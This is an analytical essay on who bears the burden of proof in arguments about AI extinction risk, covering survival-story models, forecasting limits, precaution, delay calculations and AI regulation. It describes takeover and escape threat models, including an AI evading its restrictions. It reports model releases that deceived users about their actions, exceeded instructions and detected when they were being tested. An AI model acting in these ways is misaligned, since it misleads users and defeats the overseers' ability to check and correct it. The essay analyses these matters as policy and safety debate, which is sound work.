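The usual rule is that anyone who makes a claim must support it if challenged. Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who wrote several books on argument, distinguished doubting a claim from asserting its opposite. Someone who is not convinced that AI would kill everyone only has to say what is missing from the case. Someone who says that people would survive has made a prediction and must give reasons for it. People arguing about AI often move from doubting to predicting without giving those reasons.

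A presumption is a claim that everyone agrees to treat as true, without requiring reasons for it, until somebody gives a good reason not to. Criminal courts, for example, presume that the defendant is innocent. In 1828 the English logician Richard Whately argued that existing institutions deserve a presumption in their favor, so whoever wants to change them has to make the case. His rule doesn't clearly settle who has to prove what about AI, because humanity's survival and the absence of superintelligence are both part of the existing situation. People who presume that humanity will carry on as before ask for proof of danger, while those who presume that the world should stay free of superintelligence ask for proof of safety. The second presumption is about what to do, so it can't settle what to believe about extinction.

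The burden can also shift during an argument. A prosecutor has to prove guilt throughout a trial, but if she shows that the defendant's fingerprints were on the gun, he will probably lose unless he can explain them. Walton, like many lawyers, therefore distinguished the overall burden, which stays with one side, from the need to answer the latest evidence, which passes back and forth. A court also has a rule about how strong the proof must be, but the dispute about AI has no judge to set that standard or assign the overall burden.

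The evidence a person needs also depends on how much they claim. Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99 percent needs far better evidence than the claim that the risk is at least 1 percent. But saying the risk is below 1 percent is just as much a claim about the world, so when people argue in probabilities, both sides are doing more than expressing doubt.

### Asking for proof of extinction

People who predict extinction could in principle make their case with one convincing scenario, while their opponents would have to rule out every scenario, including those nobody has thought of, which is impossible. It therefore seems fair to put the burden of proof on those who predict extinction. The RAND team set up its study this way, starting from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

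Sienicki and Sienicki ask for separate evidence at every step from an AI hazard to a permanent outcome. They warn against treating exceptional performance on a cognitive task as evidence for the whole sequence. For example, an AI's ability to prove difficult theorems doesn't show whether people on a remote island would survive a catastrophe. They apply the same standard to the last step. Survivors who can no longer have children are not yet extinct, so anyone who counts them as extinct has to state the biological and technological assumptions behind that conclusion.

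In an interview linked from *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) argued that people who fear AI will destroy humanity need to make a more convincing case. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2023) complained that the pessimists lacked the large body of peer-reviewed research that supports arguments about climate change. Researchers have published more since then, which weakens the complaint. But much of this work examines concepts and possible routes to disaster, and although peer reviewers can check its reasoning, they can't check its forecasts.

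Pessimists may already feel that they bear the burden of proof. Koçak and colleagues analyzed podcast interviews and found that pessimistic conclusions about AI rested on an average of 5.85 premises, compared with 5.47 for optimistic ones. The researchers suggest that pessimists may have felt compelled to argue at greater length. The difference is small, and a longer argument is not necessarily better, since every extra premise might be false.

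RAND's word "conclusively" also sets a very high standard. If an AI had a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, nobody could show conclusively that it would, and the hypothesis would stand. Failing to prove a danger is good evidence of safety only if the search would probably have found the danger. A clear X-ray is a good reason to think that an arm is not broken, because X-rays show most breaks, but it is weak evidence that the arm is not infected. RAND carefully examined three dangers and could dismiss only nuclear war as a plausible route to extinction, so its study is not good evidence of safety even from the other two dangers it examined.

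### Asking for proof of survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, put the burden on the skeptics instead. People who expect humanity to survive AI rely on a story about the future, usually one they have never spelled out, even if they naturally call stories about AI destroying humanity speculative. Cappelen and colleagues ask them to say which story they believe and to defend it.

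The paper starts from the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes two main ways each could be false.

In a technical plateau, the science is too hard for anyone to build an AI that could threaten humanity. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this, because AI could help improve AI, and because millions of merely human-level systems in charge of weapons and much of the economy might be dangerous enough. They mention the objections that larger language models will not learn to plan and that good training data may run out. They reply that such obstacles might matter for decades, but the plateau has to last for thousands of years.

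In a cultural plateau, humanity bans research that would make AI that powerful. Governments would have to agree that the danger was real, give up large benefits and trust their rivals to do the same. A bad accident might persuade them, as the Hindenburg fire helped end the use of airships. But cars kill more than a million people a year and nobody has banned them. None of the paper's examples is old enough to show that a ban could last a thousand years.

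In the alignment story, extremely powerful AI exists but has no reason to destroy humanity. It wouldn't need to be kind. It could care only about obscure mathematics, for example, or leave for space. Cappelen and colleagues expect conflict anyway, because AI systems will need scarce resources and companies will train them to beat other companies. They also point out that an AI that left harmlessly would not end the danger, since its developers would go back to building one they could use.

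In the oversight story, people can always detect and disable an AI that is planning to destroy them. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and small risks add up over thousands of years. At a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have about a 5 percent chance of lasting 3,000 years. For a 95 percent chance of lasting that long, the yearly risk would have to stay below about 1 in 58,000.

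To get from the stories to an estimate, Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances that each one fails:

**chance of destruction = (1 − t) × (1 − c) × (1 − a) × (1 − o)**

Here t, c, a and o are the chances that a technical plateau, a cultural plateau, alignment and oversight save humanity, each on the assumption that the ones before it have failed. The paper works through some imaginary outlooks:

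| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Disagreements about each survival story multiply, so the pessimist's estimate of the risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is far too confident, given the difficulties with each story, and that the risk is probably at least 5 percent. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 percent chance of saving humanity would still need to be at least 75 percent confident that alignment or oversight will work if the plateaus fail, to bring the risk down to 5 percent.

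These estimates cover extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a future in which AI is so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They apply to a period of a few thousand years, so they are not directly comparable with forecasts for 2100.

A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes destruction unless one of the four stories comes true. The failures whose probabilities it multiplies are also the steps of an ordinary story about destruction: powerful AI is feasible, nobody bans it, its goals conflict with ours, and nobody stops it. The product is the same under either description, but the burden of defending the numbers shifts. When evidence about alignment is thin, Cappelen and colleagues ask the optimist why it should succeed. Sienicki and Sienicki would put the burden on the pessimist instead. Cappelen and colleagues give reasons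 to expect each failure, so their case doesn't depend only on shifting the burden, but a skeptic who rejects those reasons can use different numbers.

The four stories also leave out the one that matters most to people who cite past survival, in which an AI tries to destroy humanity but cannot reach everyone. The paper mentions failed attempts only as "incredible good luck" that would have to happen repeatedly. But if humans are hard to wipe out, surviving would take less luck than that. Cappelen and colleagues allow readers to add other stories, so suppose we add a fifth, in which some people survive the attempt and recover. If it has a 50 percent chance of coming true, the moderate optimist's risk falls from 6.25 to about 3.1 percent, and if it has a 99 percent chance, the risk falls to about 0.06 percent. We can't work out from the four stories which of these chances is closer to the truth.

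### Asking for proof of any number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can persuade a skeptic only with past cases, a reliable theory, or personal judgment backed by a good track record. In their view, forecasts of the probability of AI extinction have none of these.

Car insurers can estimate risk from records of millions of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing comparable cases always involves judgment, but they think extinction from AI is too different from anything in the past for us to put a figure on its probability. They say we can learn nothing from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. "Nothing" is too strong, since the fate of species that met more capable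 competitors is at least relevant. But estimates based on different past cases vary too much for any of those cases to justify a precise number.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises, so they can estimate how often very large ones happen. Physics also gives them a rough idea of how much energy would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI has no comparable theory. Some forecasters predict when human-level AI will arrive by assuming it will need about as much computation as a human brain, but even if that assumption were right, it would not tell us whether people could control the system.

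That leaves personal judgment. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 12 percent or more. It would help to know which forecasters are best at estimating very small probabilities, but Narayanan and Kapoor show how hard that is to find out. They imagine two forecasters who are equally good, always knowing the true probability, except that one never gives a forecast below 1 percent. To be fairly sure which was better from their scores, we would need around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. A good record of forecasting elections therefore can't show whether someone who gave extinction a 1 percent chance should have said one in a million.

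Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Some rules for scoring forecasts also impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens. Under such a rule, a forecaster who is unsure between several figures does best by reporting their average, which can depend mostly on the highest one. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10 percent or 0.01 percent would report about 5 percent.

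In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argues that averages mislead when estimates range over several orders of magnitude. He thinks the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is more likely than not below 3 percent. His warning applies to the example, where almost all of the 5 percent comes from the higher figure, but 5 percent is still the right answer for someone who can't tell which figure is correct.

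Readers of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised some good objections. Aryeh Englander, commenting on AI Snake Oil, asked whether uncertainty doesn't weaken the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that policies restricting AI development are likely to increase existential risk, which is itself a prediction about that risk. Another reader pointed out that an estimate of asteroid risk can ignore any human effort to deflect the asteroid, but AI exists only because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. A probability of extinction from AI therefore means little unless the forecaster says how much safety work it assumes.

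In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor call the burden of evidence "asymmetric". They would hold high estimates to a stricter standard than low ones because people use the high ones to justify restricting freedom. That might be a sensible rule for governments, but it doesn't make the low estimates more accurate. If there is no reliable method for estimating the risk, an estimate of 0.01 percent is as unsupported as one of 10 percent.

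### The model that nobody has built

Cowen asks for something more specific, a mathematical model of how AI would end the world. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, a forum post, quotes him as saying that he had asked many well-informed people for one. For COVID and climate change, people can look at models, decide whether they like them and test them against data. For AI, he could find no model at all after about 20 years of serious discussion.

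Multiplying four probabilities of failure gives a mathematical model in a loose sense, but people choose the numbers and no data can prove the model wrong. Cowen was asking for a model whose predictions could turn out to be wrong.

In a blog post, he also argued that nobody foresaw what fire or the printing press would do, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI. He wrote that people who keep arguing about AI talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than a complicated future in which things work out. He considered extinction a distant possibility, like every other particular future, and thought society should "take the plunge".

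Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen had gone from not knowing what would happen to assuming that it would be fine. We can't divide the future into 100 possibilities and give extinction a 1 percent chance because it is one of them. The possibilities are not equally likely, and anyone could make extinction look less likely by thinking up more of them. People also shouldn't treat a risk as zero until somebody proves that it exists. Alexander recalls that early in the COVID pandemic, doctors had no evidence that the virus spread between people, but reassured the public as if they had evidence that it did not.

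Cowen's warning about long arguments is better than this reply suggests. If disasters are easier to imagine than the ways people would cope with them, that is a reason to distrust a detailed story about extinction. But it doesn't tell us how much to distrust the story, and Cowen gave no figure.

Alexander's rule for complete uncertainty also has a problem. He says that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent. But AI could cause extinction, a collapse that people survive, or neither. Only one of these can be true, yet someone who knew nothing about any of them would have to give each 50 percent, for a total of 150 percent, so a person can't get a probability from ignorance alone. Alexander's 33 percent estimate for extinction comes from having thought about the question a lot, and Narayanan and Kapoor distrust that kind of judgment.

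There may be a reason nobody has built the model Cowen wants. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would result in human extinction. They ask what a model would have to include to be useful for testing a standard argument for this hypothesis, but take no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

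They explain the method with the example of someone who claims that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot test that claim, however accurate the rest of it is, but a crude model in which the Moon moves might be useful.

The argument about AI is the familiar one about a misaligned system that seeks resources, taken to the extreme: the AI dismantles everything people need to live, and no restriction can stop it. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that an informative model must meet at least these conditions:

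- It can't treat the things people care about as simple labels. If the AI has one action called "help" and another called "harm", the model has skipped the problem of saying what harm is.
- The AI must be able to change or dismantle virtually anything in its environment.
- Some outcome must represent human extinction.
- The AI must have at least one way around its restrictions, such as influencing other agents, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions or doing something its designers did not foresee.

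To illustrate the last condition, they imagine a robot whose makers have told it to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could rub out the chalk or persuade someone outside the circle to act for it.

The model should also be a serious attempt to represent reality. To prove anything with it, experts would have to work out the best strategy for each goal and show that no other strategy was much better. They can do this for some versions of poker, but not for the real world, which meets all the other conditions on the list. Each of those conditions makes a model more complicated, and a model that met them all might be far too complicated to solve.

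The alternative is to experiment, but experiments that came close to testing the hypothesis might require increasingly powerful AI, which would create the danger they were meant to measure. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that current scientific methods may be unable to determine whether AI poses a real risk of extinction.

They present this as a possibility and have not proved it. Their hypothesis also concerns goals pursued with unlimited power, which real systems may never have. They add that researchers might split the question into smaller ones that simpler models could handle. For example, a study of how quickly an automated economy grows would not need to model human values.

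The absence of a model of AI extinction risk is evidence of safety only if researchers would probably have built one had the danger been real. If such a model would be too hard to build whether or not the danger is real, its absence is almost no evidence either way, and Cowen's challenge is weaker than it looks. The same difficulty counts against anyone who claims to have shown that extinction is nearly certain.

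### Dividing the burden for comparisons

Without a tested model, people on both sides rely heavily on comparisons. One way to divide the burden of proof is to ask those who cite past survival to show that its causes would still be present after an AI catastrophe, and those who say AI is different to show that the difference would change the outcome.

People often leave the claim about causes unstated. Koçak and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the conclusions in their interviews depended on at least one premise the speaker had left out. Nearly a third of causal premises were unstated. These figures are approximate because language models filled in the missing premises.

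Two comparisons from those interviews show what each man would have to prove under this division of the burden. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block attempts at manipulation, much as a spam filter blocks junk email. Spam filters miss some messages, but this rarely matters because one junk email does little harm. LeCun would have to show that the assistants would miss nothing important or that people could recover from whatever the assistants missed. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Physics rules out perpetual motion, but no known law rules out permanent control, so the comparison doesn't support his conclusion by itself. He also says that guaranteeing safety would mean keeping the most complex software ever made free of bugs for a hundred years or more. This argument is more relevant, but he would still have to show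 that a bug would cause a disaster rather than an ordinary breakdown.

The rule is fair in at least one respect, because it applies to anyone who makes the comparison, whatever they want to prove. Someone who cites mammoths as a warning has to show that AI would share the features that made human hunters so deadly. Someone who replies that people, unlike mammoths, can organize a defense has to show that they would do so in time. Under the rule, it is also not enough to reply that asteroids are made of rock and AI of silicon, because any two cases differ in countless ways.

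The burden of proof is less fair to people who only doubt that the past is reassuring. The disasters humans survived eased after a time, left some places habitable and did not hunt down the survivors. Because these conditions occurred together, we cannot tell from history whether people needed all three to survive. Suppose each has a 50 percent chance of holding after an AI catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of survival is then 87.5 percent if any one condition is enough, but 12.5 percent if people need all three.

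If someone shows that one of these conditions would be missing, others can no longer rely on the record, though this does not show that everyone would die. The person does not have to prove that the difference would change the outcome, because they are raising a doubt rather than making a prediction, a distinction Walton drew. Anyone who predicts extinction does have to support that prediction, as does anyone who predicts survival, even if the case for extinction is poor.

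How hard these burdens are to meet depends on whether the AI still needs people to keep it running. If it does, those who say it would prevent recovery have to name something that would keep killing people after the AI broke down. If it doesn't, those who expect people to survive need evidence that the AI would leave them alone or could not find them.

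## Who must prove what before AI is built

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI while people still disagree about whether it could cause extinction. If they decide nothing, developers will keep building more capable systems. They therefore need a rule for acting on inconclusive evidence, and a sensible rule depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

### Two errors that differ in cost

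The English judge William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when guilt is at least ten times as likely as innocence, a probability of about 91 percent. If the probability of guilt is 50 percent, the court should acquit, even though the evidence favors neither side.

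The same reasoning applies to a dangerous technology. Let H be the harm from going ahead if the technology turns out to be disastrous, and L the loss from holding back if it would have been fine. It is better to hold back when

**probability of disaster > L ÷ (L + H)**

If the disaster would be 99 times as bad as the loss, the threshold is 1 percent. Someone who thought the evidence about AI was evenly balanced would then want developers to stop until they could show that the risk was below 1 percent.

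In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, but that building it too fast is reckless. Only building it too fast could leave nobody alive to correct the mistake. A government that delays AI for a year and then finds the fear groundless can end the delay, though it can't bring back anyone who died waiting for a cure.

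Past survival is therefore a weak reason to proceed, even if it is decent evidence about Q. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, suggests in the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that people should judge AI as they judge airlines, by whether it runs on time and has gone years without a crash. Airlines reached that standard largely by investigating crashes and then changing their planes and training. Humanity learned from past disasters in much the same way, so anyone who cites that record as a reason to build an AI that might kill everyone is assuming that people could learn from a failure they might not survive.

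People can still learn from smaller failures. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt the systems in which it trains and tests its models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes extra barriers between the models and the internet, and tests in which the company's strongest models try to break out. This kind of learning works if developers notice small failures before large ones happen. It would not work with an AI that behaved well until it was strong enough to overpower people. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already made the general point that, because of the possibility of existential risk, "we can't just be reactive".

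### The precautionary principle and its critics

The precautionary principle has a weak form and a strong one. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a well-known weak form. It says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Hardly anyone disagrees with this, but it doesn't specify how much evidence a government needs or how much it should spend.

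In 1998, scientists and activists meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, proposed a strong form of the precautionary principle. They wanted people to take precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established, and they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including doing nothing. Banning a pesticide may prevent cancers but reduce harvests, so the principle rules out both the pesticide and the ban. People overlook this, he thought, because they notice some risks and ignore others. His objection applies to AI. The strong form forbids building a superintelligence because it might kill everyone, and it also forbids not building one because people might die of diseases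 it would have cured.

Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, replied in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that the principle needs three settings: how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence must be, and what precaution to take. A precaution is acceptable only if the same settings don't rule it out too. Suppose the harm is human extinction and the evidence is a plausible account of how it could happen. These settings rule out building superintelligence if the accounts of AI takeover are plausible. They allow a delay unless somebody can give an equally plausible account of how the delay would end humanity. Steel also asks for the least burdensome precaution that works, so he would prefer a short delay to a ban if both prevented the harm.

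In a 2014 paper, the risk writer Nassim Taleb and four coauthors proposed applying the precautionary principle only to ruin, meaning harm that is global and irreversible, and using ordinary cost-benefit analysis for everything else. They single out ruin because even small risks of it add up when people keep taking them. They exempt nuclear power because even a very bad accident affects a limited area. AI that could take over the world would clearly count as a ruin risk.

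However, the paper's main example was genetically modified crops, which Taleb and his coauthors wanted to restrict severely. In 2016 the US National Academies found no good evidence that the modified crops then on sale were riskier to eat than ordinary ones. Taleb and his coauthors were more worried about ecosystems than about food, but the example shows that somebody still has to judge whether a route to ruin is plausible. Sunstein himself supported special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as people considered the costs, so he and the principle's defenders disagree less about extinction than about pesticides.

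### What a year's delay would have to achieve

We can work out how much a delay would have to lower the risk to be worth its cost in lives. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, so that delaying it by a year would cost 60 million lives. In a world of 8 billion people, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million deaths on average. The delay would break even if it lowered the risk by

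**60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points**

The assumption is extreme, since no medicine would reach everyone at once or stop every car crash and war. If AI prevented a tenth of the deaths, the break-even figure would be 0.075 percentage points, about 1 in 1,300.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the possible benefits very seriously. He compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to have risky surgery, because 170,000 people already die every day. If AI kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect to live about 1,400 more years, compared with 40 now. With a chance x that AI kills everyone at once, launching it immediately raises life expectancy if

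**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

which is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to the expected 40, the limit would be 33 percent.

Those limits compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. He usually finds that the best delay is less than ten years, and when the risk is low, it is often best not to wait. Waiting is most useful when safety improves fairly slowly, because a short wait is enough if it improves very fast, and waiting gains little if it hardly improves. For many cases, he recommends moving quickly until developers have a very capable system, then pausing briefly before full deployment.

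The answer depends heavily on how many people would die during the wait. Suppose the risk is 20 percent now and falls by a tenth each year, so that waiting ten years would cut it to 7 percent. At the real death rate, about 0.75 percent a year, that wait would raise the average person's chance of living to see a successful launch from 80 to about 86 percent. Bostrom's basic model uses a constant death rate, which is 2.5 percent a year if people have an average of 40 years left. At that rate, waiting would gain almost nothing. But the world's population is fairly young, so the real rate is much lower for now, and the constant rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay.

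In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström strongly objects to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He reads it as mostly favoring a rush to superintelligence, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's claims are narrower. In his preface to the forum version, he warns that the best timeline also depends on important factors he did not cover. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reply to one critic explains that counting only existing people may be part of a sensible moral view, but need not be the whole of it.

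The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but someone who would rather live out an ordinary life could not opt out of a superintelligence that another person launched.

Delay is much easier to justify if future generations count. Suppose that extinction would also prevent 800 billion future lives, roughly 6,000 years of births at today's rate. A year's delay that led to 60 million deaths would then save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.007 percentage points, or 1 in 13,000. Anyone who counts future lives must also count other dangers that AI might remove. The tournament's superforecasters put the combined risk of extinction from nuclear war, disease and natural disasters at roughly 0.09 percent by 2100, or about 0.001 percentage points a year. That adds little to the case against waiting, though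 Bostrom expects such dangers to grow as other technologies advance.

These calculations justify a delay only if it lowers the risk. If careful developers stopped and careless ones caught up, the risk might rise. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### Against placing the burden on developers

Vermeer argues mainly from lost benefits. Large benefits increase L in the threshold formula, so people should accept more risk before they hold back. His other reason is that the catastrophe is uncertain, but that doesn't make its probability low, and he gives no figure to compare with a threshold. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, adds that people could stop building more powerful systems and keep using the ones they have, which could still transform science and medicine. If she is right, people would lose only the extra benefits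 of the next systems by delaying. Those could still be large, since Bostrom's 1,400 years would require superintelligence.

The burden of proof may also be impossible for anyone to meet. If current methods can't determine whether AI poses a real risk of extinction, as Kovarik and colleagues suggest, then asking developers to prove safety amounts to a ban. Regulators in other fields avoid this by asking for less than certainty. Drug regulators, for example, approve drugs that harm some patients if the benefits outweigh the harm. A workable rule for AI would have to set an acceptable level of risk and specify what evidence would be enough.

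Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient than restrict who can build AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that limiting powerful AI to a few approved companies would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power. It would also make everyone depend on a few models, so one flaw could cause failures everywhere. They favor policies that help no matter who builds the AI, such as stronger computer security, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

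Much of this is worth doing under any rule, because better defenses could prevent catastrophes and help people survive them. But part of resilience is recovering from damage, and a society can't recover from extinction. This approach works well against AI that still needs people to keep it running. It offers less against a self-sufficient AI that has already taken control, although good defenses might stop it from getting that far.

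Amodei (2026) makes a different case for going ahead in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects the idea that AI has a fixed chance of causing disaster, because the risk depends on how people build it. He thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, and that stopping would be infeasible and undesirable. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. The complaint is fair, but if Amodei is right that the risk depends on how people build AI, that is a reason to place the burden of proof on developers, because they make those choices and have the best access to the evidence.

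### Drugs, reactors and AI

In the United States, a company that wants to sell a new drug must first use controlled trials to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. Congress added the requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly asking the company for better evidence, and she did not have to prove that the drug was dangerous. Critics of the FDA argue that patients die while good drugs wait for approval, and that officials get more blame for approving a bad drug than for delaying a good one.

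Nuclear regulation is a closer match for AI, because nobody can measure the risk of a meltdown through repeated trials. Applicants instead use what engineers know about a reactor's pumps, valves and backup power to calculate how often it would fail. They have to satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before they can build or operate a plant. This burden has also done harm, because where utilities burned coal instead of building reactors, air pollution killed far more people than nuclear accidents probably would have.

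The United States has no comparable federal license for AI. The Statement on Superintelligence, which Hinton signed, called for a ban until developers met two conditions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published it in October 2025. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposed guidelines for the company's own training runs. The next day, six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The European Union (EU) already had a law. The table compares these approaches with drug and nuclear licensing.

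| Rule or proposal | Who must show something | What they must show | To whom | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval | The manufacturer | The drug is safe and effective | The FDA | They can't sell it |
| US nuclear licensing | The applicant | The plant adequately protects the public | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | They can't build or run it |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Anyone who wants to build superintelligence | Scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it | No body named | The ban stays |
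| OpenAI's guidelines | The team running the training | Its safeguards are good enough | OpenAI's senior leaders | Any one of them can stop the run |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | They have assessed and reduced serious risks | The European Commission | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide sales or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and possible withdrawal of the model |
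| White House accord | The companies that signed | They have internal safety controls | An outside auditor and a committee of the board | No legal penalty |

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should be able to make such an argument that a system is safe enough to develop or release. British regulators required safety cases from offshore oil companies after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The method can fail if nobody tries hard to find the flaws. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft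 was safe and treated the task as paperwork.

OpenAI's guidelines guard against this by requiring a colleague from outside the training team to write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument. The team must answer it, Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Training stops automatically if nobody responds in time to a high-priority safety alert. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The bigger weakness is that OpenAI judges its own safety case.

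Two of OpenAI's decisions in September 2026 show how much depends on what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The company canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that it sometimes deceived users about what it had done and went beyond its instructions, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI acted on bad news about its own product, even though doing so probably cost it money. The earlier GPT-6 Astra, according to Rodriguez, could tell about half the time that it was in a test, so its good behavior proved little. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, but the company released it anyway. An FDA reviewer with evidence this inconclusive would normally have refused approval.

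Outside evaluators could make such evidence more reliable. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo may publish its findings, and OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but says they fall short of the access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Evaluators who report a danger may also have no power to stop the training.

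The EU comes closer to placing a legal burden on developers. A model trained with more than a set amount of computation counts as posing systemic risk, and a developer who disagrees has to give the Commission convincing reasons. But developers don't need permission to release a model, so the Commission usually has to find a problem and act on it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires less. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the state can fine those that don't. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets both laws, applies mainly to models the company has released and only in some cases to models used internally. If an AI escaped human control during training, most of these duties might not yet apply.

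Under an audit requirement such as the one in Illinois, an outsider checks the developer's work. But if the auditor only has to check whether the company followed its own safety plan, a company with a weak plan can pass. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments, academics and civil society should help set the limits for what is safe enough, rather than leaving companies to decide alone.

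By the end of November 2026, both leading US developers had called for stricter rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each new level of capability. It named no one to judge the demonstration and set no penalty for going ahead without one. Amodei's proposal gave the job of judging to government. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), authorities could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk or failed the safety standards for its level of capability. Authorities would apparently have to establish that a risk was unacceptable, while developers would have to meet the safety standards.

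A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Developers would then need approval before deploying an advanced system, and some violations could bring 20 years in prison. Unlike the Statement on Superintelligence, the bill sets no condition for lifting the ban, so no evidence of safety could end it without a new law. The bill was still in committee in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026), and Sanders plans to revive it in January.

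Casar answered Amodei's essay by repeating that AI too powerful to control should be illegal, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. The two plans also differ in what happens if nobody can tell whether an advanced model is safe. Amodei would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. The work would then continue unless the authorities extended the wait or found another reason to step in. The bill would bar developers from deploying the model until the department approved it, however long that took.
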